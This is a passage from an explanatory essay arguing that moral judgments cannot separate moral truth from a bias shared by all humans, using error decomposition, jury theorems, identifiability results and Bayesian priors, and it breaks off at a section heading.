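# Why a bias shared by all humans cannot be told apart from moral truth

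## Moral judgments treated as measurements of moral truth

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people can know what is right and wrong. Much of it starts from moral judgments, which are people's verdicts on particular cases (may a doctor lie to this patient?) and on general principles (should one always keep a promise?). The philosopher W. D. Ross called these judgments the "data of ethics", a phrase Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) borrow in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* Philosophers often use them as scientists use instrument readings, as evidence for theories that fit them and against theories that clash with them.

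People make mistakes in moral judgment, just as instruments make errors in measurement. If people's mistakes differ, comparing their judgments may reveal them. But if every human made the same mistake about a moral question, everyone would agree and nobody would have reason to suspect an error. Could anyone then detect it using moral judgments alone?

In *Why Health Is Not Special*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) compared moral reasoning to curve-fitting, in which a statistician explains scattered data points by a simple underlying curve plus an "error process" that pushes the points off it. In ethics, the data are intuitions about what is right in particular circumstances, the curves are sets of moral principles, and the error process covers the ways intuitions depart from moral truth. Hanson allowed for correlated errors, meaning that a mistake about one case tends to come with a similar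 mistake about another. The philosopher Nicholas Beckstead credits Hanson with the idea and develops it at length.

### Noise, personal bias and shared bias

The picture comes down to one line:

judgment = moral truth + shared bias + personal bias + noise

A moral judgment can be written as the moral truth, meaning the correct answer to a moral question, plus an error. This equation is hard to dispute, because the error is defined as the judgment minus the truth. The substantive claim is about how the error divides into parts.

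Noise varies unpredictably between occasions and averages out over many of them. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

Personal bias is stable within one person but differs between people. For example, one judge gives longer sentences than another for the same crimes, year after year.

A shared bias shifts everyone's judgment on a question in the same direction. For example, almost everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon than high overhead. Asking more people does not reveal the error, since they see the illusion too, but measuring the moon in photographs does, because the illusion does not affect a camera.

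A shared bias can be large for one moral question and zero for another. A bias shared by all humans is an extreme case, since most of the moral errors that historians can point to, such as the defence of slavery, were widespread but not universal.

All of this assumes that moral truth is independent of human judgment, just as the moon's width is independent of how wide it looks. Many philosophers reject that assumption, and the section "Defining moral truth by human judgment" drops it. This report keeps it until then because without it, the claim that everyone is wrong may not make sense.

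### The target seen from behind

Some of these errors are much easier to see than others. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, describes four imaginary teams of five people at a shooting arcade. The members of each team share one rifle and fire one shot each. Team A's shots cluster around the bullseye. Team B's cluster just as tightly but off to one side, perhaps because of a bent gunsight. Team C's scatter widely around the centre, and Team D's are both scattered and off to one side.

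From the back of the targets, the holes are visible but the bullseye is not. An observer can still see that C's and D's shots are scattered and that A's and B's are not, because scatter depends only on where the holes lie relative to one another. But the observer can't tell which of A and B shot well, because that depends on how far their shots landed from the bullseye.

(The book uses "noise" more broadly than the line above does. It counts stable differences between people as noise too, which suits a company that wants its staff to give consistent answers. Here those differences are personal bias.)

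Psychologists have measured the scatter of moral judgments without knowing which judgments are correct. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to rate six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save five lives by causing one death, on a seven-point scale. About a week later, the same people rated the dilemmas again. They changed 49 percent of their ratings, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. The summary *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) reports that the changes tended not to persist when participants judged the dilemmas a third time, which suggests that they were mostly noise rather than the result of further thought.

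In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a more practical question, which of two patients should get a kidney. Their 404 participants saw six of the comparisons repeatedly over three to five sessions, and on average gave a different answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time. They switched more often on hard comparisons, which had considerations on both sides. But some participants came to weigh fewer factors as the sessions went on, which looks more like a new way of deciding than like noise.

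So moral judgments are noisy, and researchers can estimate how noisy without settling any moral questions. The methods used in these two studies could not measure how far the judgments were from the truth.

### Two compasses

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, explains why the kind of error matters. He imagines a compass that points north on average. Any single reading may be off by up to 90 degrees, but equal errors to the left and right are equally likely, and each error is independent of the others. The owner can find north by averaging enough readings, because the errors cancel.

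Then someone reads the scattered compass once and sets a compass to favour the direction it happened to be pointing, again with some random wobble. Watching this reset compass for long enough reveals the favoured direction very precisely, but it does not reveal north. Beckstead calls the reset compass "better than nothing". The single reading used to set it was at most 90 degrees off, so north lies somewhere in the half of the horizon centred on the favoured direction. Further readings cannot narrow that range. The owner can work out even this much only by knowing how the compass was set, which the readings do not show.

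Statistics has a close counterpart. Hennig (2021), in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*, studied readings of the form

Xᵢ = μ + Z + Eᵢ

where μ is the true value, Z is a single error common to all the readings, and Eᵢ is a fresh random error in each one. Nature draws Z once and never again. The average of n readings then has a variance equal to the variance of Z plus the variance of E divided by n. More readings wear down the second term and leave the first alone.

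Suppose the common error has a typical size (standard deviation) of 20 degrees and the fresh errors have a typical size of 10. One reading is then typically off by about 22 degrees. The average of a hundred readings is typically off by about 20, and more readings can't bring that below 20. Without the common error, the average of a hundred readings would typically be off by 1 degree.

Hennig proved that no method of analysis is guaranteed to converge on μ as the number of such readings grows. The readings do give some information about μ, because the model assumes that Z comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so they are helpful if Z is usually small. But they give no information about how strongly the common error correlates them, because they look exactly like independent readings scattered around μ + Z.

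### Is this more than an analogy?

Beckstead insists that moral intuitions are data in the full sense, that complete moral theories are the hypotheses, and that the analysis of error "carries over literally". He concludes from this that people who expect their intuitions to be biased should rely more on their prior beliefs. The section "What prior beliefs and simplicity can and cannot settle" covers this advice.

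Beckstead considers the objection that statistical reasoning suits science, where people learn by observing, but that other standards may apply to moral philosophy because it is a priori, meaning that people do it by thinking rather than observing. He doubts that moral philosophy is a priori, but his answer does not depend on that doubt. He uses an example from mathematics, which is a priori if anything is.

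Suppose some people want to know whether every differentiable function is continuous (roughly, whether every curve that has a definite slope at each point also has no gaps). They cannot prove it, but they have a test for whether a particular function is continuous, and it gives the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. If the test's errors are independent, they can run it a hundred times on one function, and if it gives "continuous" about eighty times, they can be very sure that the function is continuous. But if the test always fails on certain types of function, and nobody knows which types, repetition soon stops helping. The difference between independent and correlated errors matters as much in pure mathematics as it does for a compass.

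I think this answers the objection as it stands. Whether errors cancel depends on how they arise, and fallible people make errors in a priori subjects too. But Beckstead had to take away the mathematicians' ability to prove the theorem to make them resemble moral philosophers. A proof would expose a faulty test, and it is far from obvious what in ethics could do the same.

### Identifiable quantities and anchors

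A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine its value, given the assumptions made. In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) trace the term to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated the problems caused by finite samples from the limits on inference "even from an infinite number of observations".

In one of their examples, someone reports that the square of a number is 4. The number could be 2 or −2, and repeating the report a thousand times would not show which. If we also know that the number is positive, it must be 2.

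That added information is an *anchor*, a fact or assumption that fixes where the truth lies and does not come from the data under test. For a compass, a sighting of the Pole Star would be an anchor. So would the assumption that the needle's errors balance out around north. Even the scattered compass needed an anchor, because its owner could find north only by already knowing that the errors didn't lean to one side, which the needle's readings could not show.

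People easily confuse an unidentifiable quantity with other things that are hard to know, such as a quantity they have too little data to estimate. An observer behind the target who has seen only two shots come through has little idea even of where the rifle tends to hit. More shots would fix that, but they would not help the observer find the bullseye. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) asks first whether complete knowledge of everything observable would determine the quantity, and only then how well a limited sample can estimate it. An identifiable quantity can still be hard to estimate, but more data of the right kind helps. In simulations in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of statistical models of choice, doubling the number of choices under uncertainty cut the typical error in one parameter by 27 percent.

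Some moral words may well be vague, like a bullseye with a blurred edge. Even someone standing in front of it with perfect eyesight could not say exactly where it stops. This is a different problem from standing behind the target, where the bullseye is invisible even if its edge is sharp.

Some philosophers believe that there are no moral truths. If they are right, moral judgments are like shots at a blank target, with no bullseye to miss. Someone who sees the target only from behind cannot tell whether it has a bullseye, so failing to locate one is not evidence that there isn't one.

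### Three people and six scores

In the example used from here on, Ana, Ben and Chloe each consider two cases. In the first, a person lets a nearby child die when they could have saved the child at some sacrifice to themselves. In the second, the child is far away and the sacrifice would be the same. Ana, Ben and Chloe each score the person's conduct in both cases from 0 (not wrong at all) to 100 (as wrong as anything could be).

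| | Nearby child | Distant child |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 45 |
| Ben | 80 | 35 |
| Chloe | 85 | 40 |

The example assumes that wrongness comes in degrees and that all three people use the scale in the same way. These assumptions make the truth easier to find than it would be in practice.

Ana scores both cases higher than Ben does. She may be too harsh, he may be too lenient, or both may be off. All three people think letting the distant child die is much less wrong. They may be right, or distance may lower everyone's scores by the same amount even though the two cases are equally wrong. How much of this could anyone settle from these six scores, or from billions more like them?

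## Why no amount of human agreement separates truth from a shared bias

We can work out from the six scores how Ana, Ben and Chloe differ from one another, but not how wrong it is to let a distant child die. One line of algebra proves that we couldn't work that out even with billions more scores like them.

### Two worlds, one set of scores

For person i and case j, the equation for moral judgments becomes

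Jᵢⱼ = Tⱼ + Sⱼ + Pᵢ + Nᵢⱼ

where Jᵢⱼ is the judgment, Tⱼ is the moral truth about the case, Sⱼ is the shared bias on that case, Pᵢ is the person's own bias and Nᵢⱼ is noise. The personal biases average to zero across all people, because any other average would be an error that people have in common, and it would belong in Sⱼ.

Now choose any number dⱼ for each case, add it to the truth and subtract it from the shared bias:

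(Tⱼ + dⱼ) + (Sⱼ − dⱼ) + Pᵢ + Nᵢⱼ = Tⱼ + Sⱼ + Pᵢ + Nᵢⱼ

The dⱼ cancels, so every person's judgments stay the same. Truth and shared bias affect the judgments only through their sum, and infinitely many pairs of numbers have the same sum.

In the example, suppose there is no noise, Ana's personal bias is +5, Ben's is −5 and Chloe's is zero. Here are two worlds that fit the scores:

| | Truth, nearby child | Truth, distant child | Shared bias, nearby child | Shared bias, distant child |
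|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance matters | 85 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance doesn't matter | 85 | 85 | 0 | −45 |

Ana's score for the distant child is 45 whether distance matters (40 + 0 + 5) or doesn't (85 − 45 + 5). The other five scores are also the same either way.

Many other combinations of truth and shared bias also fit. The truth about the distant child could be any number on the scale from 0 to 100, with a shared bias from +40 to −60 making up the difference.

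The argument needs only that a different truth, combined with a different error, would have led people to the same judgments. The error does not have to be an amount added to the truth. For example, if distance makes people register only half of an act's wrongness, a true wrongness of 80 would produce an average score of 40, just as a true wrongness of 40 would with no error.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same equation to the labels that people attach to texts and images to train computers. It treats each label as the sum of the true label, an error that comes from the item being labeled, the annotator's own tendencies, and passing noise such as tiredness. The item's error can lead every annotator to the same mistake, for example when a sentence is ambiguous. In this equation too, the truth about an item and the error that comes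 from the item appear only as a sum.

### Same input, same output

A procedure whose only input is people's moral judgments cannot be right in both of the worlds in the table. The two worlds supply the same judgments, so the procedure returns the same answer in both, but the right answers differ. This is true of an average, a majority vote, or a neural network trained on every moral judgment ever recorded. It is also true of a philosopher who reads all those judgments and thinks hard about them for fifty years, using nothing else.

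Adding randomness doesn't help. If a procedure has a 70 percent chance of answering "40" in one world, it has the same chance in the other, so it can be right at most 30 percent of the time in the world where the truth is 85.

More data of the same kind doesn't separate truth from a shared bias either. A larger sample of people, more repetitions or thousands of further cases would give the same results whether the shared judgments were true or biased, as long as each new case has its own truth and its own possible bias.

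A particular procedure may still give the right answer. Someone who takes the average human judgment to be the truth is right if humans have no shared bias. But the judgments would be the same if that person were wrong, so they can't be the reason to trust the average.

### What unlimited judgments would reveal

We can still identify quite a lot, including the amount of noise. Comparing people's scores on the same case shows how their personal biases differ. With enough repetitions, we could be sure that Ana scores 10 points higher than Ben. The average over everyone gives the sum of truth and shared bias for each case, and with billions of scores we could know to many decimal places that the sums are 85 and 40.

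The judgments do not fix the truth about either case, the shared bias on either case, or even whether there is a shared bias.

They also leave open who judges best. One might hope that even if nobody knows the truth about the distant child, we could at least tell which of the three people comes closest to it. The answer depends on where the truth is:

| Truth about the distant child | Ana (45) misses by | Ben (35) misses by | Chloe (40) misses by | Closest |
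|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 15 | 20 | Ben |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Chloe |
| 85 | 40 | 50 | 45 | Ana |

Chloe is in the middle, but she is closest to the truth only if it lies between 37.5 and 42.5. Ana is closest if it is higher, and Ben is closest if it is lower. If the truth lies outside the whole range of human opinion, the most accurate person is the one at the nearer extreme, and we cannot tell from the scores which extreme that is.

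People often rate judges by how much they agree with everyone else, but this can rank a worse judge above a better one. Suppose the majority answers 10 out of 100 yes-or-no moral questions incorrectly. A conformist who always votes with the majority makes 10 mistakes. A perfect judge makes none but disagrees with the majority 10 times, and so gets a lower rating than the conformist.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), a study of how to choose among statistical models without an answer key, proves that for yes-or-no questions, the candidate that disagrees least with the consensus has an error rate that exceeds the best candidate's by at most twice the error rate of the consensus. In the example above, the conformist could make at most 20 more mistakes than the best judge, and makes 10 more. So agreement with the consensus is a good test of accuracy when the consensus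 is nearly always right. A bias that most candidates share does harm because it moves the consensus itself, whereas the majority outvotes biases that differ from candidate to candidate. But nobody can calculate the error rate of the consensus from the candidates' answers.

### Constant and case-specific biases

Some shared biases matter more than others. Suppose all humans are 15 points too lenient about everything. Then the true scores are 100 for letting the nearby child die and 55 for letting the distant one die. Everyone underrates both wrongs but correctly judges the first to be worse by 45 points.

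A shared bias that varies from case to case can change the order in which acts are ranked. Suppose that judgments about the nearby child are accurate but distance lowers everyone's scores by 55. Then the true score for the distant child is 95, and letting that child die is the worse of the two acts, even though all humans believe the opposite.

The gap between two judgments is the gap between the truths plus the gap between the biases. People judge the nearby case 45 points worse, so they have the order right unless shared bias raises the nearby score by at least 45 points relative to the distant one. If we knew that neither bias was as large as 22.5 points, we could trust the ranking. Much smaller biases could reverse the order of two cases scored only 3 points apart. So a ranking is safer when the gap is large, but the scores put no limit on how large the biases are.

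A constant bias does no harm when we choose the less wrong of two acts, because it leaves their order unchanged. It does matter for questions with a threshold, such as whether an act is wrong at all or bad enough to punish.

The idea that a shared moral bias is constant across cases is an extra assumption, and people's judgments support it no better than the idea that the bias varies. A constant bias also does not fit the errors that people usually worry about. If humans care too little about those who are far away, the error affects judgments about distant cases but not nearby ones.

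### Juries that share their evidence

The best-known argument for trusting large numbers of people is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a jury votes on whether a defendant is guilty, and each juror has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Suppose also that if we already knew whether the defendant was guilty, knowing one juror's vote wouldn't help us predict another's. Then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 jurors is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

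This does not solve the problem of shared bias, although it can seem to show that eight billion people can't be wrong if people are even slightly better than chance at moral questions.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene and the jurors believe it could only have got there if the person was present. Adding jurors who look at the same hair does not correct the mistake.

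They express the difference with two diagrams of causes. In Condorcet's model, an arrow runs directly from the fact of guilt or innocence to each juror's vote:

guilt or innocence → votes

In Dietrich and List's model, the arrows pass through the evidence presented in court:

guilt or innocence → evidence → votes

The jurors' votes are independent only if we hold the evidence fixed. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". In Condorcet's model the observer would learn nothing about the eleventh vote, but in reality the observer would suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too.

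Dietrich and List then define an ideal vote, which is the vote of someone who interprets the evidence as well as possible but has no other access to the facts. When the evidence is misleading, the ideal vote is wrong. They assume that each juror has a better than even chance of matching the ideal vote, and they prove two things about what happens as the jury grows:

- The chance that the majority matches the ideal vote approaches 1.
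- The chance that the majority matches the truth approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Adding jurors removes the errors people make in reading the evidence, but not any error in the evidence itself. Philosophers have since generalised this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sums up one later version as "the group cannot beat the facts."

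The same limit applies to how confident anyone should be after the vote. Suppose the evidence points the right way 80 percent of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and that before the trial guilt and innocence are equally likely. After a unanimous "guilty" vote by a very large jury, the probability of guilt is

1 / (1 + 0.2/0.8) = 0.8

The 0.2 is the chance that the evidence would point to guilt if the defendant were innocent, and the 0.8 is the chance that it would if the defendant were guilty. If each juror has a 60 percent chance of being right in Condorcet's model, and of matching the ideal vote in Dietrich and List's, the probability of guilt grows as follows:

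| Unanimous "guilty" votes | Condorcet's model | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.7998 |
| Millions | almost 1 | just under 0.8 |

When jurors share the same evidence, the first ten votes provide nearly all the information that voting can add. A court that convicts only when guilt is at least 95 percent likely could never convict on this evidence, even after a unanimous vote by what Dietrich and List call a "ten-million-member jury".

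Dietrich and List prove that in a very large jury, a 60 to 40 split supports the same probability of 0.8 as a unanimous vote, because 60 percent is the share of jurors who would read the evidence ideally.

### A common moral sensibility as the evidence

People who judge a moral case do not usually see a body of evidence in the way that jurors do. But something may play the same role. If humans have a common moral sensibility, meaning a set of dispositions to find some acts outrageous and others fine, then it stands between moral truth and everyone's judgments:

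moral truth → moral sensibility → judgments

This extends Dietrich and List's model, which they wrote about courts and expert panels. Later work makes the extension natural. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) applies the same reasoning to any common cause of people's opinions, whether or not it is evidence, such as sunny weather that puts all the jurors in a forgiving mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds shared language and shared concepts as common causes.

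On this reading, the ideal vote is the verdict our moral sensibility supports when someone applies it without mistakes. Asking more people gives a more precise estimate of that verdict, but whether the verdict is correct depends on the sensibility itself.

The first arrow in the diagram does not have to mean that moral truths caused human feelings. Many philosophers doubt that moral truths cause anything, but the model doesn't require it. Dietrich and List point out that a defendant's purchase of a gun is evidence of a later shooting, although the shooting did not cause the purchase. Their theorems hold as long as the facts are related to the votes only through the evidence, so moral truth and moral sensibility only need to be correlated for some reason.

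If our shared moral sensibility is not correlated with moral truth, our agreement is no evidence of that truth. Suppose an act has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, and our sensibility would lead us to condemn it with 80 percent probability whether or not it was wrong. Then unanimous condemnation leaves the probability that the act is wrong at 1 / (1 + 0.8/0.8) = 0.5.

Each jury trial brings new evidence, and courts sometimes find out later that it was misleading, for example when someone else confesses. A researcher could count such cases to estimate how often trial evidence misleads, and the 0.8 in the calculation could come from that estimate. But humans have one moral sensibility, or at most a few variants of it, and moral judgments contain no record of how often it has been right. For moral judgments, the 0.8 has to come from somewhere else, such as a prior belief about how large the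 bias is likely to be, which is discussed in "What prior beliefs and simplicity can and cannot settle".

In Dietrich and List's jury model, unanimity supports a probability of 0.8 because the model assumes a rate at which the evidence is misleading. That assumption is an anchor that does not come from the votes. The six scores had no such anchor, so they supported no conclusion about the truth.

Without a good anchor, larger groups may do worse than smaller ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann divide problems into easy ones, on which each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and hard ones, on which each person is more likely to be wrong. Suppose people are right 60 percent of the time on easy problems and 40 percent of the time on hard ones. A huge majority is then almost always right on easy problems and almost always wrong on hard ones. If 80 percent of problems are easy, one person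 is right 56 percent of the time and a huge majority about 80 percent. If only 30 percent are easy, one person is right 46 percent of the time and a huge majority about 30 percent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to think that most problems are easy: someone who noticed that they were usually wrong on yes-or-no questions could reverse their answers and become usually right. This argument is good where people discover their mistakes, but much weaker in ethics, where a person who shares everyone else's error would see no mistakes to learn from.

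### Disagreement does not reveal the neutral point

So far, we have assumed that people agree about the cases, apart from small personal differences. Large disagreements between people with opposite biases would show that someone is mistaken, but finding out who, and by how much, runs into the same obstacle.

Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, proved this for Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write short fact-checking notes on posts and other volunteers rate them. The designers wanted to show notes that are good, and to avoid showing notes that merely please one political side. So the system's algorithm fits a model in which each reviewer has an ideology, each note has a political leaning, and

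rating = note's quality + (reviewer's ideology × note's leaning) + noise

Negative numbers mean left and positive numbers mean right. Reviewers add points to notes that lean their way and subtract points from those that lean the other way. A reviewer with an ideology of zero rates notes by quality alone.

Gamba and colleagues give an example with two notes. Note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left (−1). Note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right (+1). Three reviewers rate them without any noise:

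| Reviewer's ideology | Rating of Note A | Rating of Note B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −1.20 | 2.60 |

If we now move every reviewer one unit to the left, their ideologies become −1.5, −1 and 1. To keep the ratings the same, we add each note's leaning to its quality. Note A's quality becomes 0.8 − 1 = −0.20 and Note B's becomes 0.6 + 1 = 1.60. The last reviewer's rating of Note A is still −0.20 + (1 × −1) = −1.20, and the other five ratings are also unchanged. But Note B's quality is now much higher than Note A's.

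In this example, any shift of more than 0.1 units reverses the order. Gamba and colleagues prove that for any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses their ranking and leaves every rating the same. They conclude that no mechanism that uses ratings alone can recover quality, because it receives the same ratings in both situations and must give the same output, although the two rankings are opposite.

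They also list every way of changing the model's hidden numbers that preserves the ratings. Of these, only the shift of ideology can change the order of the notes. Adding the same constant to every note's quality, for example, cannot. Likewise, a shared bias can change a ranking only if it varies by case. When the average reviewer leans right, the pool's shared bias does vary by case, because it adds points to right-leaning notes and takes points off left-leaning ones.

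The real algorithm still produces an answer, even though the ratings do not determine one. Like many statistical methods, it includes a penalty for large numbers, and this penalty selects one solution from all those that fit the ratings equally well. Gamba and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the selected solution puts the neutral point somewhere between true neutrality and the average reviewer. In the example, where the average reviewer is slightly right of centre, the algorithm scores Note A at about 0.54 and Note B at about 0.86, which is the wrong order.

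They also ran simulations with 101 reviewers and 100 notes. When reviewers were neutral on average, the ten notes that the algorithm ranked highest had a total quality less than 1 percent below that of the best ten. When the average reviewer was two units from neutral, the shortfall was 21 percent. So the method works well if the reviewers' biases balance out around the truth, but the ratings do not show whether they do.

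Even a wide range of moral opinions may not include the truth. Suppose everyone cares more about people near them than about strangers, some much more and others only a little. If impartiality is correct, then even the least partial people are biased. Someone who looked only at human judgments might mistake the middle of the range for neutrality, which would then lie beyond the least partial end.

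Gamba and colleagues suggest ways to fix the neutral point from outside, such as using notes that experts have already graded or checking whether a note cites sources. These may well work for fact-checking. But experts are human, so their grades would not correct a bias that all humans share.

### A positive result and its price

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that people's judgments can be used to identify which influences on them are irrelevant. They studied reward models, which are programs trained to predict how people would rate an AI system's answers. These programs often pick up irrelevant influences. For example, they may learn to favour long answers whether or not the answers are good.

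Ng and colleagues show that it is sometimes possible to remove irrelevant influences, without knowing in advance what they are, by comparing several people's ratings. If one person's ratings depend on factors 1 to 4 and another's depend on factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4. With enough variety in the data and in the people, a statistical method can find the factors everyone shares, and it treats those as the genuine ones.

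This requires assuming that every person responds to all the genuine factors and that no irrelevant factor influences everyone. Ng and colleagues call both assumptions necessary, and say that an irrelevant factor everyone took into account would be indistinguishable from a genuine one.

In the case of the two children, distance affects everyone's scores (Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's), so the method would classify it as morally relevant. If a fourth person, Dan, gave both cases a score of 85, distance would no longer affect everyone's scores, and the method would classify it as irrelevant. But the scores alone can't show whether Dan is free of a bias that the others have or blind to something that they rightly notice. The method favours Dan because it assumes that everyone responds to all genuine factors, which rules out moral blindness from the start.

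### Is the theorem trivial?

Nobody can recover two numbers from their sum. The algebra is trivial, but the point is worth proving because people often draw conclusions that it rules out, including careful people who work with measurements for a living.

One such conclusion is that a judge whose scores are close to the other judges' scores has little bias. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, a 2026 study in which AI language models scored one another's assessments of merchant risk, measured each judge's bias as its distance from the average of the other judges. The study gives a good reason for leaving out the judge's own score, which is that with five judges, including it would make every bias look 20 percent smaller. But it then calls the results "unbiased" estimates of bias. For the distant child, the same method gives Ana a bias of +7.5, Ben −7.5 and Chloe zero, whether or not distance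 matters. If distance does not matter, all three are at least 40 points too lenient, and Chloe's true bias is −45.

Chew and colleagues do something similar when they apply their equation to data. Four annotators had labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence follows from the other. For one of their analyses, Chew and colleagues treated the consensus label as the truth and counted departures from it as errors. They found that the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs. This method helps show where annotators slip or disagree, but if all four made the same mistake about a pair, it would record no errors for that pair.

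They also propose a test of whether a task has a single truth for everyone or a different one for each annotator. They count it as support for a single truth if most disagreement comes from some items being harder than others and little comes from stable differences between annotators. That pattern suggests that the annotators are all responding to the same thing, but it would look the same whether that thing was the truth or the truth plus a shared bias.

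No one can infer accuracy from consistency. Kahneman and colleagues describe a team at a shooting arcade whose bent gunsight made it miss the target consistently.

Then there is agreement across cultures. Suppose anthropologists found that people in every society on Earth condemn some act. This would be good evidence that the judgment does not come from the customs of any one society, so it would rule out many possible errors. It would not rule out an error that comes from human nature. (Agreement that people reach by arguing with one another raises further issues, which "Convergence under argument" takes up.)

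The theorem also implies that if all humans shared a bias about distance, our judgments would look exactly as they would without it. The fact that no one has noticed signs of such a bias is therefore no evidence against it.

But sceptics can't use the theorem to show that our moral judgments are wrong. The six scores fit a world in which everyone is 45 points too lenient, but they give equal support to a world in which distance matters and everyone has judged it correctly. Both those who think that humans undervalue distant children and those who think that we value them correctly need a reason that does not come from the scores.

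## What prior beliefs and simplicity can and cannot settle

We can still estimate the truth from judgments that do not identify it if we start with beliefs about where the truth probably lies and how biased people probably are. The standard method is Bayesian statistics. We assign each hypothesis a probability before looking at the data (the *prior*), then raise or lower it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data, which gives the *posterior*. With a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1), there is always an answer, but it may depend more on the prior than on the data.

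### An estimate from unlimited judges

Suppose we want to know how wrong it is to let the distant child die, on a scale where zero is our best guess before we hear anyone's judgment. Our prior for the truth is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so we think the truth has about a two-thirds chance of lying between −1 and 1. Our prior for the shared bias is the same curve, and we think the bias is unrelated to the truth. Each judge also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, which covers noise and personal bias. The average judgment is 2.

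If the judges shared no bias, this would be a standard problem. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) derive the general solution in *The Bayesian Way*, which here gives an estimate of 2n/(n + 1) for n judges. With a hundred judges the estimate is 1.98, and the prior guess of zero hardly matters.

With a shared bias, the estimate is the average judgment multiplied by the fraction of its variance that comes from the truth:

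estimate = 2 × 1 / (1 + 1 + 1/n)

In the denominator, the first 1 is the variance of the truth, the second 1 is the variance of the shared bias, and 1/n is the variance of the judges' own errors after averaging.

| Judges | Estimate, no shared bias | Standard deviation | Estimate, shared bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
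| 100 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

If people may share a bias, asking ten of them to judge reduces our uncertainty from 1 to 0.72, and asking the rest of humanity as well can reduce it only to 0.71.

The 0.71 comes from splitting the truth into half the sum (truth + bias) plus half the difference (truth − bias). Unlimited judgments show that the sum is 2, so half of it is exactly 1. They show nothing about the difference, so half of it keeps its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 0.71. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, calls this "no Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian with a proper prior can always analyse a model that is not identified, but the posterior for some quantity will be identical to its prior.

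### Why the data cannot correct the prior

The estimate of 1.0 depends on how large we expected the shared bias to be. With unlimited judges, the estimate is 1.6 if we give the bias a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, and 0.4 if we give it a standard deviation of 2.

It might seem that we could test these priors by asking about many other moral questions. If truths and biases vary from question to question as the priors predict, the average judgments should scatter with a standard deviation of 1.12, 1.41 or 2.24, depending on which prior is right. If we observe 1.41, we can reject the other two. But this works only because we held the spread of the truths at 1. If we let that vary as well, all three estimates come back:

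| Prior spread of truth | Prior spread of shared bias | Predicted scatter of averages | Estimate when the average is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 0.4 |

These three priors assign the same probability to every set of judgments, so no set of judgments can favour one prior over another. We also cannot use judgments to test our assumption that people are as likely to be too harsh as too lenient. If we had expected truths to average 1 and biases to average −1, we would have predicted the same judgments but estimated the truth at 2.

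Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, describes the general pattern. In many nonidentified models, we can separate what the data determine (here, truth plus shared bias) from what they don't (here, how the sum divides). As data accumulate, we learn the first exactly, and our belief about the second becomes our prior belief about it, given the first. So we could have worked out the 1.0 before asking anyone, by considering what we would believe if truth plus bias turned out to be 2. Gustafson adds that these limiting distributions are often narrower than people expect, and here the judgments reduced our uncertainty by almost a third, with the help of a prior that made large biases unlikely.

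If we left the bias out of the model in our example, we would be certain that the truth is 2, but entirely because we had chosen to ignore the bias. Gustafson, in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, questions the conventional advice to simplify a model until the data identify everything in it.

Some priors do let the data settle the matter. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior can sometimes make a quantity identifiable for a Bayesian when it otherwise would not be. For example, someone might be certain that every act scores either 0 or 100 for wrongness and that no shared bias reaches 50 points. Because this prior rules out every competing explanation in advance, that person could conclude from the average scores of 85 and 40 that letting the nearby child die is completely wrong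 and letting the distant one die is not wrong at all.

### Using many priors

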